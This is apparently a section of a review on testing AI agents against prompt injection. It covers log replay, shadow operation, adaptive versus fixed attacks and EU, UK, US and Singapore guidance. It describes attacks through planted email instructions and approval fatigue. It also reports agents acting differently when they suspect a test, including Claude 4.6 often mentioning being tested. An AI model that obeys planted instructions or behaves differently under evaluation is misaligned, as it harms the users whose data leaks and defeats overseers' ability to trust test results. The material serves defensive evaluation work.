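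The replay forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. They did better where a forecast matters more, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If the replay software had matched the live product exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21.

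The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, so it contained little that resembles the office agent's work. Each replay also stopped after one reply, so it could not include an attacker who responds to a refusal. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues would help with such rare failures only if the attackers did not adapt.

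Replaying past sessions with a new model is harder for agents than for chatbots because agents' tools depend on the state of the world. If the new model runs a different search from the old one, the log contains no result for it. Using live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI tried having another model simulate the tool results for about 120,000 Codex sessions run by its own staff. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services.

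A model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, which is close to chance. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool results and invented data, so a setting that one generation accepts as real may look artificial to the next.

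Outside testers can use public conversations instead. OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI still found the old conversations useful for telling rare failures from common ones, though it tested this on chat, not agents.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, an agent receives real inputs as they arrive, but software blocks its actions. A company might give a new version of the office agent a copy of each request while the old version does the work. The new version reads the same mail and searches the same files. When it tries to send a message, the software records the recipient and attachment, returns a normal confirmation and sends nothing. Aonzo and colleagues recommend comparing these records with the agent's behaviour in ordinary tests. If the agent attaches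 customer data in shadow operation but never in tests, the tests have missed that behaviour.

The illusion that the agent's actions have taken effect is hard to maintain over a long task. If the agent looks in the sent folder for a message that the software blocked, it will find nothing unless the software also keeps a false record of the message. A colleague who never received the message won't answer it, so the agent can't go on to the next step. Shadow operation therefore suits short tasks better than a week of correspondence. Shadow operation also protects people only from the agent's actions, because the agent and its testers still read real mail.

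### An opponent without the signs of a test

An agent's awareness that it is being tested matters most for defences that rely on the agent's own choices. A rule that blocks it from sending attachments to outside addresses works whether or not the agent suspects a test, and a filter written in ordinary program code produces the same result for the same text. A filter that is itself a language model may be affected by signs of testing in the text it reads.

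If an agent suspects a test and refuses every planted instruction, it never proposes the forbidden call, so the fixed rule meant to block that call is never tested. Testers can avoid this by sending the call directly to the rule instead of relying on the agent to propose it.

Realistic traffic gives the agent no signs that it is being tested, but it contains few or no attacks. The agent in the earlier example, which obeys half of all planted instructions, had about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 ordinary sessions. Suppose that in tests it suspects a trap four times out of five and never fails when it does. Its failure rate under test would drop from 50% to 10%, but 29 independent attacks would still have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. If it recognised every test and never failed one, no number of test attacks would expose it, and the ordinary sessions would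 be better evidence. The argument for ordinary traffic is therefore decisive only when the agent recognises nearly every test and behaves very differently when it does.

Testers can also hide attacks in realistic traffic. If the company spread 299 independent attacks over 10,000 sessions and none succeeded, it would reach the same 1% bound that required 1.5 million clean sessions in the earlier calculation. The attacks would make up about 3% of the traffic, so the agent would have little reason to treat a given morning's mail as a test.

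There is some evidence that attacks based on real use are useful. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had turned failures of a long-running agent into adversarial tests, and that improving performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Anthropic has brought outside attackers closer to the live product with a one-week bug bounty, which pays people for the prompt injection weaknesses they find. Contestants can avoid exposing other people's data by attacking only their own accounts.

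Unannounced attacks on other people's sessions are harder to justify. OpenAI replayed only conversations from users who allow their data to be used, and it removed identifying details first. A company can ask its employees for similar permission without saying when the tests will happen, but it can't easily ask the customers whose messages are in those employees' mailboxes. Removing the customers' names and addresses protects them, but careless removal can leave inconsistencies that reveal the test to the agent.

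A successful attack could also do real damage. The company can plant a false customer list and direct the stolen copy to an address it controls, but an agent that obeys the instruction may take the genuine list instead. Blocking the final message, as in shadow operation, prevents that leak but makes the test somewhat less realistic. The planted email may still lead the agent to neglect the employee's real request, so someone has to watch these sessions and be ready to finish the work.

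## What do developers, institutes and laws ask for?

Anyone planning a test attack on the office agent has to decide who carries it out, how many attempts they get and which defences stay on. Laws and official guidance now settle some of these choices, but mostly for the model inside the agent rather than the agent the company buys.

### The law in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Models with systemic risk are those capable enough to endanger public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

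The clause requires adversarial testing but specifies little about how to do it. It doesn't set a number of attempts or require attackers to adapt, and it refers to the model, not to an agent with tools. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists tracking and reporting incidents as a separate duty, two points later. A developer therefore can't use a year without incidents as a substitute for adversarial tests.

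The rules took effect in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that only buys an office agent has no duty under Article 55.

### What the EU's Code adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to fulfil these duties. It is voluntary, and its opening section states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter contains the details on testing. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they expected only about 5 to 15 developers to fall under these rules.

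The chapter requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples are jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards. Developers must also test their safeguards under this pressure, and more thoroughly if their case for releasing the model depends on them. If that case relies on a filter to catch requests for help with a biological weapon, a sample of ordinary chats that the filter handled well would not be enough evidence.

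An appendix on how to run the tests requires testers to at least match the ability of the relevant "misuse actors" to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, though it doesn't mention adaptive attacks by name. A fixed attack set falls short of that standard if a realistic attacker would rewrite a failed attempt and send it again. A developer who wants to use only a fixed set would have to argue that real attackers wouldn't do this.

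The appendix has no minimum number of attempts either. It specifies resources instead:

- Testers need enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of them.
- They need enough computing power for long runs and repeats.
- They need adequate access to the model, which can include its gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards.

Access to a version with few safeguards is especially useful because it can serve as the positive control that Kaur recommends. But two developers could meet these requirements and still report very different success rates if they allowed different numbers of attempts, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show.

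The chapter also covers only models, not the systems that other companies build with them. But it requires testers to match the model's expected use, including its tools, so a developer that expects its model to run office agents should test it with something like a mailbox and a file search. The chapter does not require anyone to test a particular company's mail filter or permission rules.

The chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and privacy is one of the examples they have to consider. A stolen customer list would count only as part of a much larger risk. A developer could plausibly meet the chapter's requirements with extensive tests of jailbreaks and few tests of planted instructions, although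 planted instructions are the office agent's main problem.

### Monitoring as an extra duty

Developers who follow the Code must test their models and also monitor them after release. The chapter's examples of monitoring include user feedback, incident reports, privacy-preserving logs and bug bounties, in which outsiders probe the model directly.

Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to its least restricted version. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not intentionally disrupting the service, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Developers may also have to carry out a broader assessment if monitoring produces worrying results.

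A developer can skip the independent evaluations and the free access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on light tests of ability, apart from small differences that don't increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

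A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, the developer knows it well, and the developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A clean record can therefore count indirectly as evidence that a model's risks are acceptable. But a developer may have no grounds for concern about an old model only because nobody attacked it hard. The tests of ability also measure how much harm a model could help someone do, not how easily someone could jailbreak it.

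The exception matters less for the most capable new models, because they would outscore any model released before July 2025. A newer model can become a reference only after a full risk assessment, which includes testing its safeguards under attack.

### Advice from Britain, the United States and Singapore

Government institutes give more practical advice, which developers are free to ignore. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK, recommends five steps:

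1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably with the attackers considered and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep certain people from using the system at all.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The accepted evidence includes red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards as a set or individually, automated attacks, and tests on existing datasets. A fixed set of attacks therefore counts, although fixed attacks made the defence MetaSecAlign look far more secure than it was. The institute partly makes up for this by advising developers to have third parties gather or review the evidence. This advice comes from *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which is accompanied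 by a template of questions for developers. The paper and template concern misuse by the model's own users, so they cover the employee as a potential attacker but do not cover the stranger's email.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes existing evaluations as a "patchwork of evidence" that is hard to connect to real decisions. In its example, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards, then uses this estimate in a model of how much the AI would help an attacker. Effort can be easier to interpret than a success rate. In the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, for example, defeating PIGuard took 46 queries, which is roughly three times as many as Spotlighting required but still very little work.

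The US government's advice deals directly with planted instructions. In January 2025, CAISI concluded from its experiments with AgentDojo that "evaluations need to be adaptive". The strongest stock attack succeeded in 11% of cases against the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while the strongest attack that the British and American testers designed for this model succeeded in 81%.

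The same model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. A developer who tested both versions with only those attacks would have reported a big improvement in security, without knowing that a small team could reverse most of it. The model is long out of date, so the results are now more useful as evidence about testing methods than about current agents.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which CAISI took as a sign that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of their target. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because CAISI used one model and all four environments belong to one framework.

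A later post, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, helps testers choose attacks for a fixed set. In the second Gray Swan contest, attacks that worked on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A set collected from weak models may therefore be far too easy for a strong one to resist. The results also showed no uniform link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a buyer can't substitute ordinary benchmark scores for attack results.

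*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes red-teaming as effective at finding weaknesses but warns that red teams sometimes miss them, especially when several agents interact. People and attack programs can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading models, although developers have made this much more laborious.

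They also want evaluation reports to state the system's version, its environment, the task, how testers drew out the behaviour, what counted as success, and which assumptions connect the results to real risk. The version and environment matter because an agent is often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same model in a chatbot. Article 55 mentions only testing the model, which may make an agent look safer than it is.

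A companion report to the Consensus divides testing among the companies involved. For the office agent, the model's developer would attack the model before release. The agent's maker would attack the whole agent, including its tools, and keep doing so as its abilities change. The company that uses the agent would test its own connections and settings, for example by simulating a compromised calendar service. A company may easily overlook this last task because it assumes its vendor has done it, but the vendor can't know which services the company will connect.

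Attackers can also target the people who supervise the agent. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind on attacks that exploit approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so a company that relies on human approval has good reason to include this kind of attack in its tests.

In 2026, China's industry ministry warned about weaknesses in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A Chinese research academy then launched a project to red-team open-source applications.

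### What developers publish

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 follows much of this advice. The table shows how the company obtained the attack results described earlier.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 contest scenarios | 1,130 saved attacks from a public contest | 1 and 15 | Off |
| 129 web environments | Professional attackers | 10 per environment | Off, then on |
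| 40 coding and 14 graphical-interface scenarios | Shade, an automated attacker | 200 per scenario | Off |

The saved attacks are a fixed set, so using them alone would not satisfy CAISI's advice. Shade comes closer because it works on the model under test and makes many attempts. Only the web test shows what the added safeguards contribute.

None of these tests used real sessions. Anthropic has published figures from real use of Claude Code, but they cover serious harm that users had not asked for, not resistance to attackers. A company choosing a model for its office agent would need both kinds of figure and couldn't calculate one from the other.

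Comparing developers is harder, because VentureBeat found no breakdown by number of attempts from Anthropic's main rivals. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, similarly notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models. The first principle it proposes is comparability between companies.

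Adaptive attacks make test results hard to compare. Article 55 calls for standardised protocols, and the Code calls for reproducible evaluations. A fixed attack set is the easiest test to standardise and reproduce. An expert who invents new attacks for each model gives a harder test, but if few attacks succeed, that may only mean that the expert performed poorly.

One option is to standardise the attacker instead of the attacks. Every model would face the same attacking program, with the same access and the same number of attempts, as in the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues. But in those experiments Gemini 4 Argon resisted the two weaker attackers in every scenario, so a standard that specified either one would already be too easy for that model. Somebody would have to keep replacing the attacker, and retest older models each time to keep scores from different years comparable.

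### A rating based on attacks

Buyers may prefer a single rating to several system cards. The AI Risk Quadrant bases its ratings on documents, whereas *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, bases them on attacks. It covers models, agents and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The score reflects an attack's impact, likelihood and measured success rate, and uses weights and standard thresholds to help organisations decide what to deploy.

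Testing a filter with attacks supports claims about it better than the vendor's manual does, but the score depends on how good the attacks are. Suppose a rater expects two serious attacks a year on an office agent, each of which would cost the company €100,000 if it succeeded. For an unprotected GPT-5 Mini, the expected annual loss would be zero using the fixed template's results and €150,000 using the adaptive search's. Both calculations are reproducible, but the first underestimates the loss.

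The figure of two attacks a year is also an assumption, and a red team cannot measure how often real attacks happen. That evidence has to come from real traffic, incident reports or knowledge of who would want the customer list. A rating that combines the likelihood of an attack with its success rate therefore needs observation as well as probing, and a buyer should ask where each number came from.

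### Claims that go further than the test

A vendor could truthfully advertise that its office agent runs on a model whose developer follows the EU's Code, but this would not show a buyer that the agent is secure against planted instructions. The Code covers the model rather than the agent, and it focuses on much larger harms. Adherence is not even conclusive evidence that the developer has complied with Article 55.

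The Singapore Consensus overstates a result in a way that makes AI systems look less safe. Bengio and colleagues write that a large competition identified over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 production AI systems. They are referring to the first Gray Swan contest, in which more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. That figure counts successful attempts rather than separate weaknesses, and a contestant could use the same working trick many times.

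The number 19 comes from the organisers' later rerun of selected attacks. The contestants attacked agents built on 22 models. Those agents worked with simulated tools, so "production AI systems" makes them sound closer to finished products than they were.

The Consensus also reports that Apollo Research claimed less than its scores might have allowed when it tested Claude 4.6. The model often mentioned being tested, so Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.
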